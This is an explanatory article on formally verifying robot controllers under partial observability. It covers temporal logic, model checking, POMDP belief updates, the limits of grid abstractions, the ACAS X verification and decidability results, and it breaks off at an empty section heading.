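# Formal verification of robots under partial observability, from grid worlds to physical machines

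## What does it mean to verify a robot formally?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. Computer scientists developed it for programs and digital circuits, and roboticists have applied it to robots since the 1990s. Robots are harder to verify because no model captures the physical world completely and because their sensors make errors, so the controller (the software that picks the robot's next action) often has to act without access to the robot's true position. Engineers call this condition partial observability.

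Formally verifying a robot means proving that a model of it meets a specification. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as a representation of what engineers know about the robot, its surroundings and the uncertainties that affect both. A specification is a precise statement of required behaviour, together with any assumptions about things the robot cannot control. The proof is about the model, so its guarantee applies to the physical robot only as far as the robot behaves like the model. A model of a robot on a grid leaves out much of its physical motion.

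### Verification, synthesis and testing

Verification in the narrow sense checks whether every execution of an existing controller meets the specification. It either confirms this or produces a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that ends in a violation. Synthesis starts from the specification alone and looks for a controller that guarantees the required behaviour. It produces either such a controller or evidence that none exists. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the emphasis in robotics has moved towards synthesis, partly because planning and reinforcement learning already use the same mathematical models.

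Testing runs the robot, or a simulation of it, on selected cases. Falsification is a form of testing that searches for inputs that make the system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that need no description of the controller's internal workings, so they can be used on systems far too large to verify. However, failing to find a failure does not guarantee that none exists, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out.

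Testing can easily miss some faults. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car in which one component planned the path, another braked hard when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and a third limited how quickly the steering could turn at low speed. Each was simple to build and sound on its own. But when the car pulled away from low speed into a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made it run wide. The braking component then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could get stuck in the turn, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. To find this fault, a tester would have had to try that particular combination of turn, speed and barrier.

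### Transition systems and temporal logic

The simplest model in common use is the transition system. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow which under each action, a set of starting states, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. A path is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the relation at every step. If an action can lead to several next states, the model includes all of them to represent disturbances or the choices of other agents.

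For example, a delivery robot might operate in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from one end to the other. The action "right" moves the robot to the next higher cell, or leaves it in place if it is in cell 4. The action "turn left" takes it out of the corridor, which brings it to the delivery point from cell 4 and causes a collision from any other cell. The transition system has six states: the four cells, "delivered" and "crashed". The robot may start in any cell, and once it has delivered or crashed, it stays in that state.

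To say what the robot should do, engineers usually write a formula in linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced as a specification language in 1977. The logic takes basic facts such as "crashed", joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that refer to time:

- "Always $p$", written $\Box p$, holds on a path if $p$ is true in every state of the path.
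- "Eventually $p$", written $\Diamond p$, holds if $p$ is true in at least one state.
- "$p$ until $q$", written $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$, holds if $q$ is true at some point and $p$ is true at every point before it.

The last operator is the basic one. "Eventually $p$" is shorthand for "true until $p$", and "always $p$" means that "not $p$" never happens.

For the corridor the specification is

$$\neg\,\text{crashed}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{delivered}.$$

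This is a reach-avoid property, which requires the robot to enter a goal region without ever entering an unsafe region on the way. Both conditions are needed because a robot that never moves satisfies "always not crashed", and a robot that scrapes along a wall before arriving satisfies "eventually delivered".

Nesting the operators allows more complex tasks. Manganaris and colleagues use an office building in which a robot must keep returning to two offices forever ("always eventually" in each), stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and go to the break room at least once. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use a 25-cell grid with a task that can be written in one line of logic: visit cell 8, then cell 1, then cells 10, 17 and 25 in any order, while always avoiding cells 2, 14 and 18.

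### How model checking finds a proof or a counterexample

Model checking verifies a system by exhaustively searching a finite model of it. Suppose an engineer proposes a simple controller for the corridor: move right twice, then turn left. The model checker tracks the robot's cell and the number of moves made so far. It begins with all four starting cells. After one move the robot can be in cell 2, 3 or 4, and after two moves in cell 3 or 4. From cell 4 the left turn ends in "delivered", but from cell 3 it ends in "crashed", so the search returns a counterexample: cell 1, cell 2, cell 3, crashed.

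The counterexample also suggests how to fix the controller. If the controller moves right three times before it turns, every starting cell leads to cell 4, and every path ends in "delivered". The search proves this by visiting eleven combinations of cell and move count (counting the final state) and finding no others to visit. Four test runs would also have proved it here, since each starting cell allows only one path. But when actions can have several outcomes, the number of paths grows very fast, while the search still handles each state only once.

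A finite path is enough to refute a safety requirement, but it cannot refute "the robot visits the office again and again", because the robot might still return later. Model checkers therefore turn the negation of the specification into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. The checker then combines the automaton with the transition system, so that each combined state records the robot's position and its progress towards a violation. A violation exists exactly when the checker can reach a marked state that lies on a cycle. The counterexample is a path to that cycle, followed by the cycle repeated forever.

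The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined model, which is at most the number of robot states multiplied by a factor exponential in the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the main difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies with each component added to the model. One robot on a 25-cell grid has 25 possible positions, but five robots have almost ten million joint positions. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. Compressed representations of the state space and techniques that skip equivalent orderings of events let researchers check larger models, but they do not eliminate the problem.

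Model checking has found faults in real robot software. Alice was a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers could send the car commands to pause, run or shut down. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues modelled the software that handled these commands in Spin, a widely used model checker, and wrote down seven requirements. One was that a pause command to a car still in service must eventually bring the software into its paused state. An early version failed because the software read the latest command only at the start of each processing cycle. If a pause command arrived in mid-cycle and a run command came straight after it, the software never processed the pause and the car kept driving. Spin could prove the requirements once the team had added assumptions to the model, for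 instance that the software runs at least once for each command sent. The real program did not guarantee this, so the team changed it to queue the commands and handle them one by one.

### Why robotics adopted grids

An exhaustive search requires a finite number of states. Alice's command logic met this requirement, but a robot's position can take infinitely many values, so roboticists who wanted to use temporal logic for motion first had to divide space into finitely many regions.

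Researchers have used temporal logic for robots since at least 1995, when they used it to generate and check a supervisory controller for a walking robot (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009, *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*). The approach took its lasting form about ten years later. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used a model checker to find a discrete plan that satisfies a temporal logic formula, then translated the plan into continuous motion designed to satisfy the same formula.

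Kloetzer and Belta (2006), in *A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications*, automated every step from specification to controller for robots whose motion follows linear equations. Their software first divides the state space along the boundaries mentioned in the specification, such as the edges of obstacles and goal regions. For each pair of neighbouring regions, it checks whether some feedback controller can drive the robot from every point in one region across the shared boundary into the other. If so, it adds that transition to a finite model. The software then finds a sequence of regions through a search similar to model checking, and runs the matching feedback controllers in that order to produce the motion.

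In a two-dimensional example, the robot had to repeatedly visit three regions in order while avoiding three obstacles. The finite model had 33 states, and the whole computation took about 14 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. A four-dimensional example produced 295 states, and building the model alone took 68 seconds. Kloetzer and Belta acknowledge that their method is conservative, so it can fail to find a plan when one exists. One reason is that it requires a controller that works from every point of a region, even when the robot would enter at only a few of them.

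These plans fixed the robot's route in advance. *Where's Waldo?* (2007), by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, extended the framework to tasks in which the robot reacts to its sensor readings, and their 2009 paper developed this approach further. The specification has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot does its task". Synthesis becomes a game between the robot and an adversarial environment, which moves first at each step. Solving this game for unrestricted temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used a restricted class of formulas for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states, and found that it could express most of the tasks they encountered.

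Their largest single-robot example was a simulated robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions under ten rules. The first version of the rules produced no controller, because the rules were impossible to obey when a dog and a cat appeared together. One rule required the robot to start herding any cat it sensed unless it was busy with a mouse, another required it to start herding any dog unless it was busy with a cat, and a third forbade it to herd both at once. A programmer writing the controller by hand could easily have overlooked the conflict.

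Grids (and partitions into irregular cells, which work the same way) thus let roboticists use the tools of computer science, but they came with a strong assumption about sensing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues explicitly assume that their sensors always give the correct state of the world, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research. The plan also requires the controller to have access to the robot's current cell at all times.

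### Chance and hidden state

A real robot's wheels can slip, so the same action can have different outcomes. A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends a transition system with probabilities for these outcomes, where $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The controller still receives the current state before each decision. Verification now means determining the probability that the robot satisfies the specification, and synthesis means finding a controller that maximises this probability. Algorithms for checking probabilistic programs date from the 1980s, when the main concern was the correctness of randomised algorithms. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count PRISM and Storm among the mature general-purpose tools for such models today.

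Suppose that each move in the corridor fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. The controller that moves right three times and then turns is no longer safe. From cell 1 it succeeds only if all three moves work, which happens with probability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A controller that reads the current cell moves right until the robot is in cell 4 and only then turns left. It never causes a collision and delivers with probability 1, although failed moves delay it a little.

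That result holds only if the robot can read which cell it is in. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) describes the normal case, in which sensor errors and missing information keep a robot from ever knowing its exact state. An underwater vehicle, for example, estimates its position with large errors. A robot arm that lifts an oil container may have no reading of how full it is, and an almost empty container can tip over when the arm grips it from the side.

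A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose controller receives observations instead of the state. The model contains a set of possible observations and, for each state $s$, the probability $O(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ there. Different states can produce the same observation, so a single reading rarely settles where the robot is. The controller can, however, combine all past actions and readings into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. If the belief is $b$, the robot takes action $a$ and the sensor then returns $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

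$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action. The factor $O(o \mid s')$ then gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief contains all the information in the robot's history that is useful for choosing actions.

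### The corridor with a noisy sensor

Now suppose that every move in the corridor succeeds again, but the controller can no longer observe which cell the robot is in. There are doors at cells 1 and 3. A sensor reports "door" with probability 0.9 when the robot is at a door and with probability 0.2 when it is not. The initial belief assigns probability 0.25 to each of the four cells. The sensor reports "door", the robot moves one cell right, and the sensor then reports "no door".

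| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After seeing "door" | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| After moving right | 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| After seeing "no door" | 0 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The first reading multiplies the belief in cells 1 and 3 by 0.9 and the belief in cells 2 and 4 by 0.2, and rescaling gives the second row. The move then shifts the belief one cell along. Cell 4 gains the probability from cell 3 and keeps its own, since a robot already there stays put. The reading "no door" has a probability of 0.8 in cells 2 and 4 but only 0.1 in cell 3, so it nearly rules out cell 3. It doesn't distinguish cell 2 from cell 4, because neither has a door.

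With full sight, the plan "move right until the robot is in cell 4, then turn left" was proved correct in every case. Without it, the natural substitute is to treat the most likely cell as the true one. That cell is now cell 4, so the controller turns left and causes a collision with probability about 0.46, even though the corridor, the robot's motion and the specification are unchanged.

The task is still solvable. If the robot moves right twice more before it turns, it is certainly in cell 4, whatever the sensor reports, because moves never fail. But if moves then begin to fail with probability 0.1, the same two moves raise the probability of being in cell 4 only to about 0.92. Further moves bring that probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. This is the usual situation for a robot. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020) conclude more generally in *Stochastic Finite State Control of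 POMDPs with LTL Specifications* that when both sensing and motion are imperfect, a guarantee that a robot satisfies a temporal-logic specification can only be probabilistic.

Computing that probability is far harder than it is for an MDP. The corridor has four cells, but the robot's possible beliefs about its position form a continuum, so a model checker cannot list them. One way to make the search finite is to discard the probabilities and keep only the belief support, the set of states with nonzero probability. After the "no door" reading, the support is cells 2, 3 and 4, which is enough to show that an immediate left turn could end in a collision, but not how likely a collision is.

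## What does a proof on a grid leave out?

A grid world records only which cell the robot occupies at each step. Where a real robot goes next also depends on its speed, its heading, its shape, the strength of its motors and whatever it touches. Most formal work on robots still uses discrete models. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found 117 that describe the robot by states and transitions, and 12 that use differential equations, the usual mathematics of continuous motion. Discrete models suit software such as Alice's command handler, which has no momentum. But a property proved for a discrete model of a moving body may not hold for the machine itself.

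### Momentum

Suppose the cells are 0.5 m wide and the robot drives at 1.5 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, and 0.2 s pass between the decision to stop and the start of braking. The robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m during the delay and 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m while braking. It needs about 1.4 m to stop, or almost three cells.

On a typical grid, "stop" means the robot stays in its cell, so a plan that drives to the last free cell before an obstacle and stops there passes verification. If the real robot decides to stop as it enters that cell, it hits the obstacle at about 1.36 m/s.

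Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a general condition for avoiding such collisions. They modelled the robot as a hybrid system, which combines discrete control decisions with continuous motion, and checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera. For a stationary obstacle, the robot may choose a new course and accelerate only if its distance $d$ to the obstacle satisfies

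$$d > v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $b$ the braking deceleration, $A$ the greatest acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between control decisions. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it can react, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The proof holds for all values of these parameters, so one proof covers many robots.

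Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions for moving obstacles, inaccurate sensors and weak brakes. With the example's numbers, their formulas give the following distances. Every row except the second assumes a steady speed during the delay.

| Assumption | Distance needed | In cells |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors, full brakes, stationary obstacle | 1.43 m | 2.9 |
| Robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay | 1.77 m | 3.5 |
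| Measured position is wrong by up to 0.1 m | 1.53 m | 3.1 |
| True speed is up to 0.1 m/s above the reading | 1.60 m | 3.2 |
| Brakes deliver half their normal deceleration | 2.55 m | 5.1 |
| Obstacle approaches at up to 1 m/s | 3.13 m | 6.3 |

An engineer can repair the grid model in two ways. One is to keep the robot below about 0.82 m/s, so that if it decides to stop on entering a cell, it comes to rest inside that cell. The other is to include speed in the state, so that "stop" has different outcomes at different speeds. This lets the robot drive faster but adds a dimension to the model.

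### Heading, shape, timing, force and position

Most grids let a robot move right and then immediately up, whereas a car has to follow a curve. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, therefore used three dimensions to model a simulated vehicle that patrols a maze, two for position and one for heading. This model still leaves out momentum, because the controller sets the wheel speed directly and can change it instantly.

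The robot's shape matters as soon as it is not a point. A robot 0.8 m long and 0.5 m wide that turns on the spot sweeps out a circle 0.94 m across, nearly two cells. Planners often account for shape by treating the robot as a point and enlarging every obstacle by the radius of that circle. This blocks a doorway 0.8 m wide, although the robot could drive straight through it.

A discrete model also leaves out what happens between its time steps. If two robots exchange cells in a single step, they never share a cell in the model, but the physical robots meet head-on. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) deals with this by recording, for each transition, both the cells the system can reach at the end of a period and the cells it can visit on the way. In the maze example of Reissig and colleagues, the guarantee applies only at sampling instants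 0.3 s apart. At the highest speed in the model, the rear wheels travel 0.27 units of length in that time, more than a cell's width of 0.2 units. The vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between two samples without violating the specification.

A grid can also leave out the limits of a robot's motors. The action "go to the next cell" works only if the robot can get there from every point of its present cell within one step. With a weak motor or a strong disturbance, the robot may not be sure of reaching any single cell. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) gives a method for such systems, in which an action leads to a set of cells instead of one. The drawback, as the paper's experiments show, is that the model has more transitions and more possible behaviours.

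Contact is harder to represent on a grid, where "grasp" or "push" is an action that succeeds, perhaps with some probability. The physical result depends on friction, where the gripper touches the object and how the load is distributed, and velocities can jump on impact. The almost empty oil container, for example, tips over when a robot arm grips it from the side. Contact also affects driving, because braking depends on how well the wheels grip the floor. Mitsch and colleagues allow for a robot that accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground, if someone can state how weak the brakes may become.

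Finally, a controller that reads the robot's cell needs a sensor that never reports the wrong one. A positioning system accurate to 5 cm along each axis can report the wrong cell whenever the robot is within 5 cm of a boundary, and these border strips make up 36% of the area of a 0.5 m cell. Reissig and colleagues can model such errors by letting the component that converts measurements into cells return any of several cells for the same position. Their controller must then work for every reading that could occur. This handles confusion between neighbouring cells, but it helps far less in the corridor with two doors, where the robot gets the same reading in two cells that are not adjacent and need different actions.

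### When a finite model is sound

An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for the real system. It is sound if whatever an engineer proves about it also holds for the system. For a controller that reads only the robot's cell, Reissig and colleagues worked out the exact condition, which they call a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states it compactly. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set of states that the robot can reach in one step from state $x$ under command $u$. Let $H(x)$ be the cell that contains $x$, and let $\hat F(c,u)$ be the set of cells that the abstraction lists as successors of cell $c$ under $u$. Any command that the abstraction offers in a cell must be available in every state inside that cell, and it must satisfy

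$$H(F(x,u)) \subseteq \hat F(H(x),u).$$

Every real motion has a matching transition in the finite model, so every real path corresponds to a path through the cells. If no path through the cells violates the specification, no real path does either. The model may also contain paths that the robot cannot follow, so a path through the cells may violate the specification even when no real path does.

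The grid with the simple "stop" action fails this test because the robot can leave its cell after the command, and the model has no transition for that. Suppose an engineer adds the missing transitions but leaves speed out of the state. A robot anywhere in a cell, moving forward at 0 to 1.5 m/s, can come to rest in that cell or any of the next three, so "stop" needs four outcomes. The model is then sound but useless near obstacles. A robot at rest in front of a wall has the same state as one arriving there at full speed, so stopping appears to risk a collision even for the robot at rest.

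This effect spreads from cell to cell. If every action in a cell has a possible outcome inside an obstacle, the search for a controller marks that cell as unsafe. It then marks any neighbouring cell where every action could lead to an obstacle or a marked cell. This can continue until the starting cell is marked, and the search then reports that no safe plan exists, even if a simple one would work on the real robot.

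Adding speed to the state removes this problem, but some excess transitions remain in any model made of cells. Take a robot that moves forward at exactly 1.5 m/s, with a time step of 0.2 s and cells of 0.5 m. It advances 0.3 m per step, so after one step it is either in the same cell or in the next. The abstraction must contain both transitions, and a path through it can take the same one every time. After ten steps the real robot has advanced exactly six cells, but in the abstraction it can have advanced anywhere from zero to ten. One path stays in the first cell forever, which rules out any proof that the robot eventually arrives. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) calls transitions back to the same cell "stuttering transitions" and paths that cannot happen in reality "spurious trajectories", and attributes both to a time step that is too short.

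These extra transitions matter less when an engineer can bound the robot's motion more tightly. In the maze example, the software of Reissig and colleagues computes where the robot ends up if it starts at the centre of a cell. It then draws a box around that point, large enough to contain every end point the robot could reach from elsewhere in the cell, and adds a transition to each cell the box touches. The size of the box depends on the command. When the robot drives straight ahead at top speed, the half-width of the box grows from 0.10 to about 0.12 in one step, because a small uncertainty in heading becomes an uncertainty in position.

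The resulting model had about 91,000 cells and 37,266,181 transitions, and the software found a controller in about half a second. The team then tried a cruder bound for the same maze and vehicle, using the worst case over all commands. This produced 43,288,873 transitions, only 16% more, but the software could no longer find any controller.

There are remedies besides tighter bounds. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a counterexample from the model checker, tests whether the real system could make each transition in it, and deletes the transitions it could not make. For transitions that lead back to the same cell, an engineer can prove that the system must leave the cell in finite time. Smaller cells also help but make the model larger.

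### Growth with dimension

If an engineer divides each of $n$ state variables into $k$ intervals, the grid has $k^n$ cells. Twenty intervals per variable gives a coarse grid, with half-metre cells in a room 10 m long or 18-degree steps for a joint that turns full circle. A step of 18 degrees moves the end of a one-metre arm by about 31 cm.

| System | State variables | Cells at 20 per variable |
|---|---|---|
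| Robot on a floor (position and heading) | 3 | 8,000 |
| Quadrotor (position, orientation and their rates of change) | 12 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Seven-joint arm (joint angles and velocities) | 14 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Reissig and colleagues computed their 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, computing a model of the quadrotor would take about eight years and a model of the arm about 3,100 years, even with one transition per cell, and a real model needs several for every command in every cell. Faster computers help only a little, because halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 8 for the robot on the floor and by 4,096 for the quadrotor.

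These figures assume that the controller can read the state. A controller that has to act on a belief faces a harder problem still.

### ACAS X: checking a grid against continuous motion

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a real product that shows what a grid can leave out. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, the system already required on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X warns the pilot when another aircraft comes too close and issues a vertical instruction, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

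Its designers modeled the choice of instruction as an MDP in which both aircraft climb, descend or turn with certain probabilities. They divided the state space into a grid and computed a large table of scores, one for each instruction at each grid point. The scores include a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. In flight, the software looks up the grid points around the current situation, interpolates between their scores and selects the instruction with the highest score.

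Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table against a separate model with continuous motion. For each instruction, they traced the flight path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules allow. The path curves while the aircraft changes its vertical speed, then becomes a straight line. The instruction is safe if, at every point on that path, the other aircraft is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet away vertically. They proved in KeYmaera that an aircraft following instructions that meet this condition never has a near-collision in the model. The condition reduces to a formula in the current positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it at each grid point without simulating flights.

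The team evaluated it at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's instruction failed the condition at 15,160,434,734 points (2.3%) where another available instruction would have met it. With a pilot who reacts at once, there were 15,639,730,729 such points (2.4%). The other points are not all safe, because at some of them no instruction meets the condition.

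In one of these cases, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, and is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude well before they meet horizontally, so they cross safely. But the table's instruction is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft cross within 67 feet of each other vertically. The team traced the fault largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers began improving it.

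Many of these billions of cases need not end in an accident, because the model assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course and that the pilot follows the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), the team accepted an instruction if a later one could still correct it. This left between 31.6 million and 898.7 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. Some of those may be harmless too, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Simulations by the ACAS X developers had independently revealed a similar failure of the "do not climb" instruction, so testing could also find this kind of fault. The formal comparison added a check of every grid point and supplied difficult cases for further tests.

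Even this check left gaps between the grid points. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "level off" 8 and "descend" 0 at one point, and "climb" scores 0, "level off" 8 and "descend" 10 at the next. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 8 and 5, so the software selects "level off", even though it is not the best choice at either point. Checking only the two points would not test that selection. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

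They also explain that they did not simply verify the MDP because such an analysis inherits any errors from dividing the motion into steps. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had taken that approach, applying probabilistic model checking to an MDP based on the same design. The continuous model avoids those errors but does not address perception, because it assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and velocities, which no real sensor provides.

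### Where grids remain useful

Manganaris and colleagues compare discrete abstraction with other ways of verifying learned controllers. They rate it highly for its strong guarantees and for the range of specifications it supports, including everything that linear temporal logic can express. But they call the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and say the models grow too quickly to be practical. They say researchers have been turning to methods that scale better but usually support simpler specifications, such as staying out of a region or reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles.

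This judgement applies to grids that have to represent the robot's motion. A grid or a map of rooms can still be a good model of a task, such as "collect the parcel, then visit both offices, and keep out of the conference room while it is busy". Each transition then stands for a manoeuvre that a lower layer of software carries out. The plan is valid for the robot if the lower layer guarantees that every manoeuvre avoids obstacles and ends in the intended room. Service robots that plan on room-level maps rely on this split between planning and execution.

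Mitsch and colleagues proved part of what such a lower layer needs. With their controllers, the robot never collides while it is moving, and under stated conditions it also reaches waypoints and crosses intersections. The conditions are needed because a robot that always brakes for obstacles may wait indefinitely behind one that does not move. An accurate room-level model therefore needs "blocked" as a possible outcome of each move. Reissig and colleagues reported that automatically constructing lower layers to carry out a given plan was still an open problem for general nonlinear systems when they wrote, with solutions only for restricted classes.

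A room-level planner also needs the robot's current room as an input. Sensors can usually identify a room more reliably than a half-metre cell, unless two rooms look alike.

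## How are finite models with hidden state verified, and what stops them from growing?

If two rooms look alike to a robot, a map of the building becomes a POMDP. Even if the model has only a few dozen states, a model checker cannot list all the robot's possible beliefs. Researchers have found several ways around this, but each requires a compromise that faster computers would not remove, because no algorithm can solve the general problem.

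### What no algorithm can decide

Suppose an engineer asks whether a controller exists that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.99, with no limit on the number of steps. A computer can answer this for an MDP in time polynomial in the size of the model. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the question is undecidable for POMDPs, so no program can answer it correctly for every POMDP.

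The difficulty lies in the controller's memory. In an MDP, the best controller for reaching a goal needs no memory, so there are only finitely many candidates. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on everything the robot has done and observed. For example, if the robot in the corridor starts in cell 1, has no sensor and fails to move with probability 0.1, trying to move three times before the left turn gives a success probability of 0.73. Four tries raise this to 0.948, five to 0.991 and six to 0.999, so each higher target requires a longer count. An engineer can easily work out how far to count in the corridor, but for POMDPs in general no computable formula gives the amount of memory needed.

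A robot without a sensor also shows why the problem is undecidable. Its controller is a list of actions, and the model becomes a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a list of symbols and accepts it with some probability. It is undecidable whether there is some list that such a machine accepts with a probability above a given threshold. A program that could answer the engineer's question for every POMDP could also decide this, so no such program exists.

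*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program can still find a controller that keeps the robot safe forever with a probability above a threshold, if one exists. A robot that stays safe forever will, with probability 1, at some point hold a belief from which a controller can keep it safe for certain. If the probability of ever reaching such a belief is above the threshold, so is the probability of reaching one within some finite number of steps. The controller only has to remember that many steps, plus a finite amount of information to stay safe afterwards. A program can therefore check all finite controllers in order of size, but it runs forever if none meets the threshold.

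The problem becomes decidable under certain restrictions. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) reviews several of the results in this table.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal with at least a given probability, in any number of steps | Undecidable |
| The same, within a fixed number of steps | Decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
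| The same, with a deterministic controller that has a fixed number of memory states | Decidable |
| Reach the goal with probability 1 | Decidable |
| Satisfy any temporal-logic formula with probability 1 | Undecidable |
| The same, with a controller of any finite size | Decidable (EXPTIME-complete) |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably requires exponential time in the worst case.

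A step limit makes the problem finite by limiting the number of histories, but four actions and six observations still allow 6.3 × 10¹³ histories of ten steps. *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Newaz and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work by planning for only a sample of the possible observations. If the robot receives an observation outside the plan, it has to plan again, and the plan's failure rate is at most the probability of this happening. The safety requirement limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, but the probability of entering one at some point during the run can be higher.

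A limit on memory helps for a different reason. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory states, and its current memory state and the latest observation determine both the next action and the next memory state. Once an engineer has chosen such a controller, the robot's state and the controller's memory state together form a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. A model with 1,000 states and a controller with five memory states give a chain of at most 5,000 states. A model checker can compute the controller's exact probability of success in polynomial time, but finding a good controller is hard.

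### Tracking only what is possible

If the robot must succeed with probability 1, a verifier can replace each belief with its support, the set of states that are possible under that belief, because the exact probabilities hardly matter. A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ supports. For a robot on a 7 × 7 grid, that is $2^{49} - 1$, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and a computer listing a million per second would need almost 18 years to list them all.

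Usually only a small fraction of these supports can occur, because the sensor rules out the rest. If the sensor always reports the correct row of the grid, every support lies within one row, and only 7 × (2⁷ − 1) = 889 remain.

In the corridor with reliable moves, a search through four supports proves that three moves right and a left turn always work. If moves can fail, cell 1 remains possible however often the robot moves and whatever the door sensor reports, so the method correctly finds that no controller delivers with probability 1. It does not show that six moves right would bring the probability above 0.998.

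Chatterjee and colleagues built a tool that handles any temporal-logic formula in this way. For tasks such as returning to two offices forever, the controller must record both the support and, for each state, whether the robot will keep coming back to it. In theory this can take up to $2^{6n}$ memory states, which is more than 10⁸⁸ for the 7 × 7 grid. The team's main shortcut was to keep this record only for states in the current support, so the running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest support that occurs, not with the size of the model. Without such shortcuts, the tool could not solve any of their examples.

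With them, it solved navigation tasks in two office hallways with up to 709 states in at most 20 seconds. A maze task with 258 states took 11 minutes, but a task in which a rover samples rocks took only 15 seconds with 3,921 states. The rover's position is known and only the quality of the rocks is hidden, so its supports stay small. In another maze, making the robot's restart position more uncertain raised the time from 0.2 to 6.6 seconds, even though the number of states stayed at 23.

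These guarantees hold even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the engineer is right about which transitions can happen. For the same reason, shields, which block unsafe actions at run time, are often based on belief supports.

### Bounding the best probability

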